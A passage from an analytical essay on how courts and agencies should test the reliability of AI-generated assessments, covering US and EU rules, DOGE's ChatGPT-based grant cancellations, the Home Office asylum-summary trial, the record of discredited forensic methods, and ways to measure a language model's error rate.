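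Smith did not order SAS to reveal its code. He thought the company could keep it secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The same approach makes sense for commercial language models, whose developers won't publish how the models work. Verifying an answer is harder to define for a language model, however. SAS's formula had one correct result for each teacher, which someone with the code and the data could recompute, but rerunning a language model only shows whether it gives the same answer again. Smith also rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use, since the Constitution requires only a rational basis for such a policy. The ruling therefore supports a right to contest a score much more than a right to an accurate one.

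The closest thing to the whole standard is M-25-21, a memo the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and write an assessment of its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system's performance, train the staff who use it, keep people accountable for it, and offer those affected a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model may test it by querying it and examining the answers, which is how anyone would have to test most commercial models.

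Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The memo is hard to enforce. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede important operations, and a person who loses a benefit generally can't sue just because the agency ignored an internal instruction from the White House. The definition is also open to argument, since an official can always claim that a model's answer was only one input among several. Under a later memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful, ideologically neutral, and acknowledge uncertainty. These requirements concern general behavior, so a model could meet them and still be bad at reading medical files.

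### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorizes, but these come with safeguards, typically including the right to human review and the right to contest the result.

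The word "solely" could let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee click a button to approve each of the computer's answers, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could hold neither company responsible, because the bank hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

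By the same reasoning, a model's assessment that a claimant is fit for work could count as the decision if officials nearly always followed it. An agency can find out whether they do only by recording how often its staff depart from the model's assessments.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check went against her. The same court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome might be. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which will weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest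 in an explanation.

An agency could produce such an explanation for a language model's answer by changing one fact in the file and running the model again. If the answer switches from "fit for work" to "unfit" when a hospital stay lasts ten days instead of two, the claimant learns that the length of the stay mattered and can check whether the agency got the dates right. But Article 22 and the two judgments are about control and explanation, and a clearly explained answer can still be wrong.

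The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with accuracy more directly. It classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, examining asylum applications and helping judges apply the law. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and how it was measured. They must also build in record-keeping and a way for people to oversee the system. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them for such uses until December 2, 2027.

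The act sets no minimum score, so "appropriate" will depend on technical standards and on what regulators will accept. It also exempts systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision, unless they profile people. The developer of a tool that summarizes files could claim this exemption, but the claim would be wrong if officials read the summary more closely than the file.

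### A yes-or-no question about diversity

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds museums, archives, films and scholarly research. In April 2025 it canceled more than 1,400 grants. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, directed the process and later described under oath how they did it.

They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The prompt requested an answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. They never told ChatGPT how they defined DEI, as the judge later noted, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, a repost of a Washington Post report. One grant would have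 paid for a new heating and cooling system at a museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that better preservation of the collection would help the museum reach diverse audiences.

This is a bad way to use a language model, but the model is not mainly to blame. A better model might well have returned the same answer, because almost any museum project relates to diversity "at all," and a 120-character answer leaves no room to express doubts. The staff could have written down a definition, had two people classify 100 grants by hand, and compared their answers with ChatGPT's. Within an afternoon, they would have seen from the museum's air conditioning grant that the prompt was too broad.

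Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked some of the terminations in July 2025 and ruled against the government in 2026. She held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, and that the way it chose them violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She called the case "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination." She also wrote, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, that the government may not make race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or sex the determining factor in such decisions. The ruling permanently blocked the terminations and required the government to rescind its termination letters, but McMahon did not order immediate payment, according to Reader Supported News.

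None of these grounds depended on ChatGPT's error rate. If it had sorted every grant correctly, DOGE would have discriminated more accurately, and the terminations would still have been unlawful. Whether the agency may decide on that basis at all has to be settled before any reliability standard is applied.

Even so, the alternative standard would probably have exposed the problem sooner. An official who had to define DEI in writing and explain to each museum why its project met the definition would have had to state the unlawful criterion openly. M-25-21 came too late to help because the budget office issued it in the same week as the terminations and gave agencies a year to comply. Review under *State Farm* would also have been uncertain, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2025 that many challenges to canceled grants belong in a specialized court for money claims against the government.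 The grantees succeeded because they had constitutional claims and well-organized lawyers, but someone whose benefits stopped after an equally careless prompt might have neither.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, took more care with a tool it built to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews using a language model. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the case has to read it. The ministry tested the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, from May to June and from September to October. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

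The trial compared officials who had the summaries with officials in the same two offices who didn't. The first group logged 334 cases and the second 95. Officials with summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way.

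The Home Office also had reviewers check a sample of the decisions. About the same proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers traced none of the failures to the tool. The ministry concluded from this that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The officials worked only with summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the comparison can't show what happens when an official receives a faulty one. The published evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a modest decline in quality. The 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time. If checking a summary properly means reading the transcript, the ministry may have moved much of the work from one employee to another. If it drops the check to save money, roughly one summary in eleven could reach an official with something wrong or missing,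 assuming the tool performs as it did in the trial.

The officials had their own doubts. Only 26 answered the main survey. Of these, 20 (77%) felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 (42%) thought it contained the right amount of information, and six (23%) were not fully confident in it. Several users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple, which was a poor choice for this purpose. An official can check a sentence marked "page 31" in a few seconds but may have to search the whole transcript to check an unmarked one.

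The ministry tested a second tool, which searches its official guidance on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries and does give references. It saved 37 minutes a case, and only 5% of the 39 people who answered that survey lacked confidence in its accuracy. The comparison is rough because finding a policy document is easier than summarizing someone's account of persecution.

Critics concentrate on what the summaries leave out. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, argues that omissions could affect outcomes in ways that nobody can see or predict. This is a serious problem in asylum cases, which often depend on whether the applicant's story is consistent. Suppose a woman mentions on page 12 that the police held her for two days, and explains on page 40 that she first said one day because she was afraid of the interpreter.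 A summary that included the discrepancy but not the explanation would make her look like a liar without containing a false statement. Open Rights Group also describes the rejected 9% as deeply flawed, but the published evaluation doesn't grade the errors by severity, so some may have been trivial.

The error rate is already dated. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, the ministry built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models, and planned a full rollout by January 2026. A newer model would probably leave out less, but the ministry would have to measure that, because the published figures describe a configuration it may never use again. In a 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister repeated the 9% figure and said the tool had not yet gone into operational use.

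English law may already require more testing. EIN, an immigration law information service, describes a legal opinion which argues that the Home Office could breach its *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case. The duty requires ministers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision. The opinion argues that, for these tools, this means investigating their accuracy, any bias, their effect on decisions, and whether the ministry could save the same time without AI. The last point is a good one, because a search function and a list of page headings might save 15 of the 23 minutes without adding false information.

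Outsiders can't easily judge whether the ministry has done enough. The ministry refused a request under Britain's freedom of information law for information about its evaluation of the asylum pilots. The information regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) because the material concerned policy still in development and included information that others had provided in confidence. A partly secret evaluation can still help the ministry improve its tool, but it's much less useful to an asylum seeker's lawyer who wants to argue that the tool misses things.

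### Whether loose evidence rules are the problem

People who want a stricter test conclude from the same cases that agencies need rules for testing evidence more than courts do. DOGE could cancel a museum's grant based on a one-line AI answer because no rule required anyone to show first that the answer was reliable. The museum couldn't object to the prompt because it didn't know one had been used, whereas a party in a trial sees the other side's evidence before the court relies on it.

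They can also point out that the substantial evidence standard and a reliability test are compatible. In *Donahue v. Barnhart* (2002), one of the decisions Gorsuch relied on in *Biestek*, Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that Rule 702 doesn't govern disability hearings. But he reasoned that experts should use reliable methods there too, because a reasonable person wouldn't base a decision on unreliable methods. Gorsuch complained that other courts had wrongly treated the absence of evidence rules as permission for an agency to rely on anything its expert says.

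The stricter camp argues persuasively that agencies should have to prove their tools reliable, but is less persuasive about the procedure. Holding a *Daubert* hearing on testing, error rates and acceptance in each of two million disability claims would be absurd, and would mostly help claimants who could afford an expert. An agency could instead prove a tool's reliability once for each configuration and kind of decision and publish the results, and lose the right to rely on the tool if it failed to do so. Claimants would then need to argue only about what was unusual in their own cases. This would give the stricter camp most of what it wants at a cost agencies could bear, provided courts enforced the requirement and waivers were rare.

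AI-generated assessments that never appear in the record are a harder problem. In the British pilot, the asylum official signs the decision, and the letter gives that official's reasons. If an AI summary left out page 40, the applicant would see only a finding that her story was inconsistent. She could appeal, but unless the ministry disclosed the summary, she would have no reason to suspect the tool, and the judge would have no AI assessment to test against any standard.

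## What discredited forensic methods show about proof of reliability

Supporters of the four views would accept different things as proof that a method works. A judge can consider how long people have used the method, whether others in the field trust it, what earlier courts decided, or how it performed in tests with known answers. For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted hair, bite-mark and bullet comparisons without asking for such tests. When scientists later ran these tests, several methods did badly, and juries had already convicted people on the evidence.

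### Hair under a microscope

An examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with one from a suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as color, thickness and pigment. A clear difference can help rule the suspect out, but a resemblance is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many other people have hair that looks the same.

FBI examiners often ignored this problem when they testified. In 2012, after DNA tests cleared several people convicted partly on hair evidence, the Justice Department and the FBI began to review old cases. By April 2015 they had examined 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped incriminate the defendant, and had found erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases*. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death,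 and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the condemned defendants had already been executed. The Equal Justice Initiative (2015), which counted 32 death penalty cases with errors in *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases*, reported that FBI examiners had also trained 500 to 1,000 state and local analysts in the same techniques.

Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis: here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) describes the kinds of error examiners made. Some implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant. Others attached a probability to the match without data to calculate one.

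The 96% figure is the share of trials with overstated testimony, and many of the hairs in those trials may have come from the defendant. A 2002 study by FBI scientists better indicates how often the matches were wrong. The scientists used mitochondrial DNA to recheck 170 hair samples from old cases. Examiners had called the hairs indistinguishable in 80 comparisons, and in nine of these (11%) the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people. The true share could be higher, because maternal relatives have the same mitochondrial DNA and unrelated people sometimes do too.

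A low rate of false matches doesn't show that hair comparison is reliable, because an examiner can achieve it by rarely declaring a match. In a 1974 study, an examiner made 370,230 comparisons between hairs from different people and failed to distinguish only nine pairs, less than one in 40,000. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, points out that the examiner knew every pair came from two different people. He therefore had reason to keep looking until he found a difference. Two Canadian examiners later tried a similar design and made no false matches, but of 15 pairs that came from the same person, both examiners recognized only two.

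The error rate is the Daubert factor that should have kept out the testimony, or at least its boldest versions. A jury told that about one in nine such matches had been wrong might still have found the evidence useful. But the review concentrated on cases from before 2000 (National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, 2015), when many courts still applied the general acceptance test. Hair examiners accepted hair comparison, they had decades of experience, and earlier judges had let them testify.

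### Bite marks

Bite-mark examiners compare an injury, usually on skin, with a mold of a suspect's teeth. In 2015 the dentists Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 certified examiners. They asked three questions that come before any attempt to match a bite to a suspect: whether the photograph was good enough to judge, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether the arches of the teeth were visible. At least 90% of the examiners agreed on all three answers for only eight of the photographs.

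PCAST found that the few studies of matching itself typically had false-positive rates above 10%, and sometimes far above, even though some of the tests were easier than real cases. It thought the method was so unlikely to become valid that it advised against spending much on research to improve it.

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field's scientific foundations for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, and reached a similar conclusion. According to Forensic Resources' summary, the review found a lack of support for the ideas that everyone's teeth are unique, that skin records the unique features accurately, and that examiners can accurately capture and interpret those features.

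Bite-mark comparison should have failed on testing, the first Daubert factor, since almost nobody had checked whether examiners could match bites to teeth accurately. Courts came to admit it partly because of *People v. Marx*, a 1975 California murder case. The appeals court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites, but reasoned that a judge or jury could examine the photographs and models themselves. The bite in *Marx* was unusually clear, and later courts relied on the ruling to admit much less clear marks. Even when a mark is clear, jurors who see that a suspect's teeth resemble it have no way of knowing how many other people's teeth would resemble it just as well.

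### Bullet lead

Bullet-lead comparison had a different problem, because the laboratory work was good. FBI chemists measured traces of elements such as arsenic and antimony in a bullet from a crime scene and in the suspect's unused ammunition. If the amounts matched, an examiner might testify that the bullets came from the same batch of lead, or even the same box.

The FBI asked the National Research Council to examine the method. In 2004 its committee found the chemical analysis sound but the conclusions drawn from it unsupported. A single batch of lead could make as many as 35 million small-caliber bullets, and nobody had studied their distribution closely enough to work out what a match meant. If half the ammunition in a town's shops came from one batch, a match with the suspect's box would prove very little. The FBI abandoned the method in 2005.

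A judge who applied the *Daubert* factors only to the chemistry could have found that it met all of them. Chemists could test their measurements, had published their techniques, knew their margins of error and agreed about the instruments. But no one knew the relevant error rate, the one for the claim that two bullets had a common origin. The Supreme Court described this gap between data and opinion in *Joiner*.

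### What the two national reviews asked for

Congress ordered a wider review, which the National Research Council published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee found that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearms comparisons, "without any meaningful scientific validation." Many of the fields had no proper way to determine error rates and no studies of how common the compared features were. The committee attributed the failures to the whole system, including poor training and a shortage of research, rather than to a few dishonest analysts.

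PCAST's 2016 report set out two requirements for forensic evidence and matched each to part of Rule 702. The first, foundational validity, matches the rule's demand for reliable methods. It means that tests have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels suitable for its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners do. The second, validity as applied, matches the rule's demand that methods be applied reliably. It means that the examiner in the case has shown the ability to use the method, used it properly this time, and claimed no more than the test results support.

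Some methods consist of precise steps that scientists can check one at a time, such as analyzing DNA from one person. Others depend on an examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect directly. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended testing these examiners as "black boxes," which means giving many examiners many samples whose origin the researchers know and counting the wrong answers. The samples should be as difficult as those in real cases, and the examiners should not be able to find out the answers. The researchers should fix their plan in advance and have no stake in the outcome, and more than one group should get similar results.

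Fingerprint comparison passed because two suitable studies had tested it. In one, FBI researchers tested 169 examiners on 744 pairs of prints. The Justice Department had once called the method "infallible," but allowing for chance, its false-positive rate could have been as high as one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in the other.

### How 22 mistakes become three error rates

Firearms examiners try to determine whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case by comparing microscopic marks. Their professional association's standard allows them to declare a match if the marks are in "sufficient agreement," meaning the examiner thinks it practically impossible that another gun made them. PCAST called this standard circular because it defines a good enough match as one that convinces the examiner.

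In four studies, firearms examiners gave 10,205 correct answers, 23 inconclusive ones and two wrong ones. But the right gun was always among the choices, so an examiner could get every answer right by picking the closest match. In a real case, the suspect's gun may not be the right one.

Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory in Iowa, ran a test without this help. It gave 218 examiners 15 comparisons each, using cartridge cases from 25 Ruger pistols. Unknown to the examiners, ten of the 15 comparisons used cartridge cases from different guns. In the 2,178 different-source comparisons that PCAST reports, the examiners correctly ruled out the gun in 1,421, falsely declared a match in 22, and answered "inconclusive" in 735.

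The error rate depends on what one does with the 735:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Include them in the total, but not as errors | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count all of them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST preferred 1.5% because prosecutors normally use conclusive answers against a defendant. Its example was a method that produced 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. An expert could report a 1% error rate for this method even though every conclusive answer was wrong.

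The 1.0% figure still has a legitimate use. To weigh a reported match, a juror needs to know how much more often examiners declare a match when the gun is the right one than when it is the wrong one. Researchers can include inconclusive answers in the totals for this comparison, provided they count them the same way for both kinds of pair. The 34.8% figure seems unfair as a measure of false accusations, because an answer of "inconclusive" doesn't connect anyone to a crime. But examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful and answer "inconclusive" for difficult pairs that they would call a match in ordinary work. If so, both of the lower figures understate how often examiners declare false matches in ordinary work.

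The chance that a particular match is wrong differs from these rates because it also depends on how often the suspect's gun really fired the bullet. Suppose a laboratory compares 1,000 bullets with suspects' guns, recognizes every true match, and falsely matches 1% of the rest. If 500 of the bullets really came from the suspects' guns, about five of the 505 matches will be false. If only 20 did, about ten of the 30 matches will be false, or a third. The method is equally accurate in both cases, but the police were much worse at choosing suspects in the second.

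Error rates also varied widely around the average. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 mistakes. Each made only ten different-source comparisons, so their combined error rate was about 40%, while the other 213 examiners made two mistakes in more than 2,100 comparisons. A defendant would want to know which kind of examiner had looked at the bullet, which is why PCAST asked for validity as applied as well as a good average.

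### When examiners know too much about the case

After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other examiners confirmed the match, and the FBI detained him. He was innocent, and Spanish police matched the print to someone else. The FBI later set up an international committee, which blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already suspects.

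Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this famous error to test other examiners. Their five experts had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time within a year. For each expert, they took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had judged a definite match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

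A colleague then gave each expert the old pair, described it as the FBI's mistaken Madrid match, and asked for an opinion based only on the prints. One expert still called it a match, three now said the prints came from different people, and one thought there was too little information to decide.

The experiment tested only five experts and gave them an unusually strong suggestion. It also had no comparison group of experts who saw their old prints again without a misleading story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same fingerprints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five experts would change their minds by chance about once in 2,000 such experiments. Difficult prints would produce more changes, but probably not nearly enough to explain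 the result. The experiment is good evidence that context can overcome experience, but not of how often it does so in an ordinary laboratory.

Looking at a suspect's print can also subtly influence how an examiner reads the crime-scene print. FBI scientists found that, in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's. Laboratories can easily guard against this by having examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's, and by having someone else withhold the confession or the detective's theory from them. The FBI adopted the first of these safeguards after the Madrid mistake.

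### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to Obama that it had substantial concerns about PCAST's logic. In its *Comments on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2016), the FBI accepted that forensic science needs high standards but complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria and overlooked published studies that seemed to meet them. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that it had asked the Justice Department for such studies and that the department had none to add.

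The complaint about the criteria is stronger. PCAST decided that firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed, though that study suggested a false-positive rate no higher than about one in 46. Fingerprint comparison passed with two studies, but one of them was consistent with a rate as high as one in 18. Requiring a second group to repeat a result is ordinary scientific practice, but a judge choosing between the two methods might reasonably care more about the error rate than the number of studies.

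Researchers have since done more firearms studies, so the dispute is now about their design. Ames Laboratory carried out a second study in 2020 and found a false-positive rate of about 0.7% for bullets. Counting even one category of inconclusive answer as an error would raise that rate to 10.13%, according to *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* (Stuckey, 2025). Even a judge who wanted to admit the evidence calculated that examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers around 20% of the time and with one another's 30% to 45% of the time.

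### Where American courts stand on firearms evidence

That judge was Justice Gould, who dissented in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), in which Maryland's highest court restricted firearms testimony. The prosecution's expert had said that bullets from a murder scene came from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. The majority held that examiners may testify that marks are consistent with a gun, but may not identify the gun as the source. It doubted the low error rates because of the inconclusive answers. It also noted that the second Ames study had not tested Taurus handguns, and that results were very different for two of the brands that were tested.

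Gould accused the majority of accepting PCAST's report uncritically. He saw no evidence that examiners use "inconclusive" to avoid mistakes in tests, and he thought the studies in which the right gun was always present still had some value. Two other dissenters would have let the jury decide whether the testimony was reliable. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes their position hard to defend in federal court.

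Most courts still admit firearms comparisons in some form. Brandon Garrett and colleagues trace the history in *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024). Early judges were skeptical and thought jurors could compare bullets themselves. Later judges welcomed experts who made bolder claims, but skepticism returned after the scientific reviews. Stuckey reports that Garrett identified 37 cases between 2005 and 2022 in which judges limited what examiners could say.

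The limits vary widely. In *United States of America v. Odell Tony Adams* (Mosman, 2020), a federal judge in Oregon excluded most of the evidence and allowed testimony only about features many guns share, such as caliber. Oregon's Court of Appeals reached a similar view in 2025, in a state case against the same defendant. In *US v. Graham* (2024), another federal judge admitted the examiner's opinion but, because of the amended Rule 702, made her keep to the Justice Department's approved wording, which forbids examiners to claim a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty." A Connecticut judge considered 21 newer studies and let examiners testify to a "reasonable degree of certainty." Colorado's Court of Appeals treated the method's weaknesses as questions for the jury. A judge in Chicago excluded firearms comparison entirely in 2023, but a successor reversed the decision the next year.

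These courts mostly had the same scientific literature. They disagreed about whether an inconclusive answer is a mistake and about how closely a test must resemble the case, and Rule 702 doesn't settle either question.

### Lessons for a new method

The history suggests that courts should be wary of tests designed by people who want the method to pass. PCAST quotes the head of the leading American company that tests forensic examiners, who said that "easy tests are favored by the community." Peer review can have the same weakness. The American Bar Association's *Bullet Points* describes a ruling by a Washington, D.C., judge that journals run by and for firearms examiners did not provide true peer review. A company that sells an AI tool, or an agency that has already bought one, has a similar reason to choose an easy test.

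A long record of use does not prove that a method is reliable, because the people who use it rarely learn when it was wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. He based that figure on the one mistake that had come to light among all identifications over 11 years. An agency would make the same error if it measured its accuracy only by counting successful appeals against its decisions.

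Small tests can mislead too. If a method makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 26% after ten tests and 3% after 100. An expert who has tried a tool a dozen times without seeing it fail therefore knows very little about how often it fails.

Courts also need to ask for the tests before a method is first used, because once one judge has admitted it, others cite the ruling and a mistake becomes hard to correct. In 2025 a Maryland appeals court threw out two men's convictions because of firearms testimony that *Abruquah* had since disallowed. A year later the state's courts refused a new trial to another man convicted after similar testimony, because his lawyer should have known that its admissibility was in dispute (Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah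 II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial*, 2026). Testing the method before its first use would have spared all three defendants these unequal outcomes.

The comparison with AI-generated assessments has limits, partly because models are easier to test. Recruiting 218 firearms examiners takes months, but a researcher can give a language model thousands of questions in a day and can withhold irrelevant facts by leaving them out of the prompt. Unlike a group of examiners, though, a model can change overnight.

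PCAST also addressed only one kind of task, deciding whether two samples have the same source. It accepted that experience might be the main basis for a surgeon's opinion of another surgeon's work, or a psychiatrist's opinion of a defendant's mental competence. Many AI-generated assessments are more like those opinions than like a bullet comparison, so PCAST's standard doesn't automatically apply to them. But a surgeon's experience deserves trust because it comes from years of training and of seeing what happened to patients, and a model's fluent answer is no evidence that it has learned anything equivalent.

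The hardest difference is in establishing ground truth, the independently known right answer against which researchers score a test. Staff at Ames Laboratory knew which pistol had fired each cartridge case because they had fired the pistols themselves. Nobody can use that method to establish what two companies meant by a phrase in their contract.

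## Whether a model's assessments can be given an error rate

Whether a model's assessments can have an error rate depends on the question it answers, because nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers. Many legal questions have no agreed answer, but plenty have one that can be checked. An insurer can compare a repair estimate with the final bill, and a clerk can look up whether a medical file mentions a hip replacement. The Daubert factors are a reasonable guide to what a party would have to show.

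The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to federal judges, has a new chapter on AI in its fourth edition. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) advises judges to apply the factors to each application rather than to AI in general. Baker and Hobart, law professors at Syracuse University, doubt that a single leading case will ever settle when AI evidence is admissible. When they wrote, they knew of no court that had worked through the factors for an AI system.

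### A fixed configuration and a stated task

The first factor is whether the method can be tested and has been. Baker and Hobart point out that with AI it isn't obvious whether to test the algorithm, the training data or the system as a whole, among other options. For a language model, it makes sense to test the whole system, including its tools and prompt, because that produces the answer a court sees. A good score for a model that can search the web is weak evidence about the same model without the web. Because answers can shift with the wording of the question, the test should also use the same prompt as the case.

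The task has to be equally definite. "Assessing medical records" is too vague to test, but a model can be tested on whether it correctly identifies files that record wheelchair use in the past year, because two careful readers would nearly always agree on the answer.

A new version of a model is a new method. Developers usually release one because it does better on average, but it can also make mistakes that the old version didn't. Suppose the old version got 950 of 1,000 test files right and the new one gets 965. The new version may have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 25 new ones. If all 25 involve handwritten notes, an agency would want to know that before switching, and it can find out by running the same files through the new version. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the New York courts' rules on AI, warns that performance is often unstable even within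 a named version. A party should therefore use a version that the developer has frozen or, if that isn't possible, repeat part of the test close to the date of the assessment.

The test cases should also be new to the model. Its training data probably include many published court decisions, and a correct answer on one of those could come from memorization rather than an ability to assess cases. Files from closed cases that were never put online are safer.

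### Questions with and without an answer key

Researchers can measure the error rate of a program that looks for tumors, because the tumor is either there or not. Baker and Hobart contrast this with predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. If a judge jails the defendant because of the prediction, nobody learns what he would have done if free, and prison may make him more or less likely to offend.

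Some questions that look like matters of opinion have answers, so a method's error rate on them can be measured. Linguists sometimes testify about who wrote a disputed letter, for example, and researchers can test their methods on texts whose authors are known. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes an experiment in which a method using the model Llama 3 picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Llama 3 is now an old model, so the experiment is more useful for showing that such a rate can be measured than for the figure itself. An expert should also hesitate to quote the figure if the real author may not be among the suspects, the same weakness that made some firearms tests too easy. The figure may not hold in another language either. Mikros cites an earlier comparison in which attribution was significantly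 more accurate in English than in Greek, even though the same people had written on the same topics in both.

No comparable test exists for whether a witness is credible. A researcher can give the same transcripts to a model and several judges and report how often they agree, but the judges could all be wrong. If officials tend to disbelieve people who mix up dates after a trauma, a model that has learned to agree with them will make the same mistake and still get a high agreement score.

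Raw agreement can also flatter a model. If judges believe 90% of witnesses, a model that answers "credible" every time will agree with them 90% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here both kinds of agreement are 90%, so kappa is zero, and the model has contributed nothing.

A model that agrees with experienced judges as often as they agree with one another might still help an agency find inconsistent decisions, but it would be misleading to call this agreement accuracy. Similarly, Williams describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from other professors. The preference may be justified, but it doesn't show how often the answers were wrong. A party that needs an error rate for an evaluative question might do better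 to separate out the parts that have definite answers, such as whether the witness gave the same time in both statements.

### How many test cases are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little, as with forensic methods. If an expert runs a model on 60 closed files and the model makes no mistakes, its true error rate could still plausibly be about 5%.

A shortcut for finding this upper limit is to divide three by the number of error-free cases, so 60 cases give a limit of 5% and 300 give a limit of 1%. An expert who wants to claim that a tool errs less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 cases without a mistake. If the tool makes one mistake, the expert needs about 470 cases.

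This calculation is valid only if the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will be used on. Three hundred files by the same two doctors provide less evidence than 300 independent files, and asking about one file 300 times only shows how consistent the model is on that file. If the party wants to make the same claim separately for back injuries and for heart disease, it needs about 300 cases of each.

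A bare error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whether a valuation is off by $200 or $200,000. Williams argues that people can't know how far to rely on a tool without knowing how serious its errors are and how likely someone is to catch them. He finds that existing studies of legal AI mostly measure only how often errors happen.

### Looking for something rare

The arithmetic of bullet matches also applies to fraud detection, where a good model can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 190 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about 72% of the flagged claims are honest.

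| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 190 | 10 | 200 |
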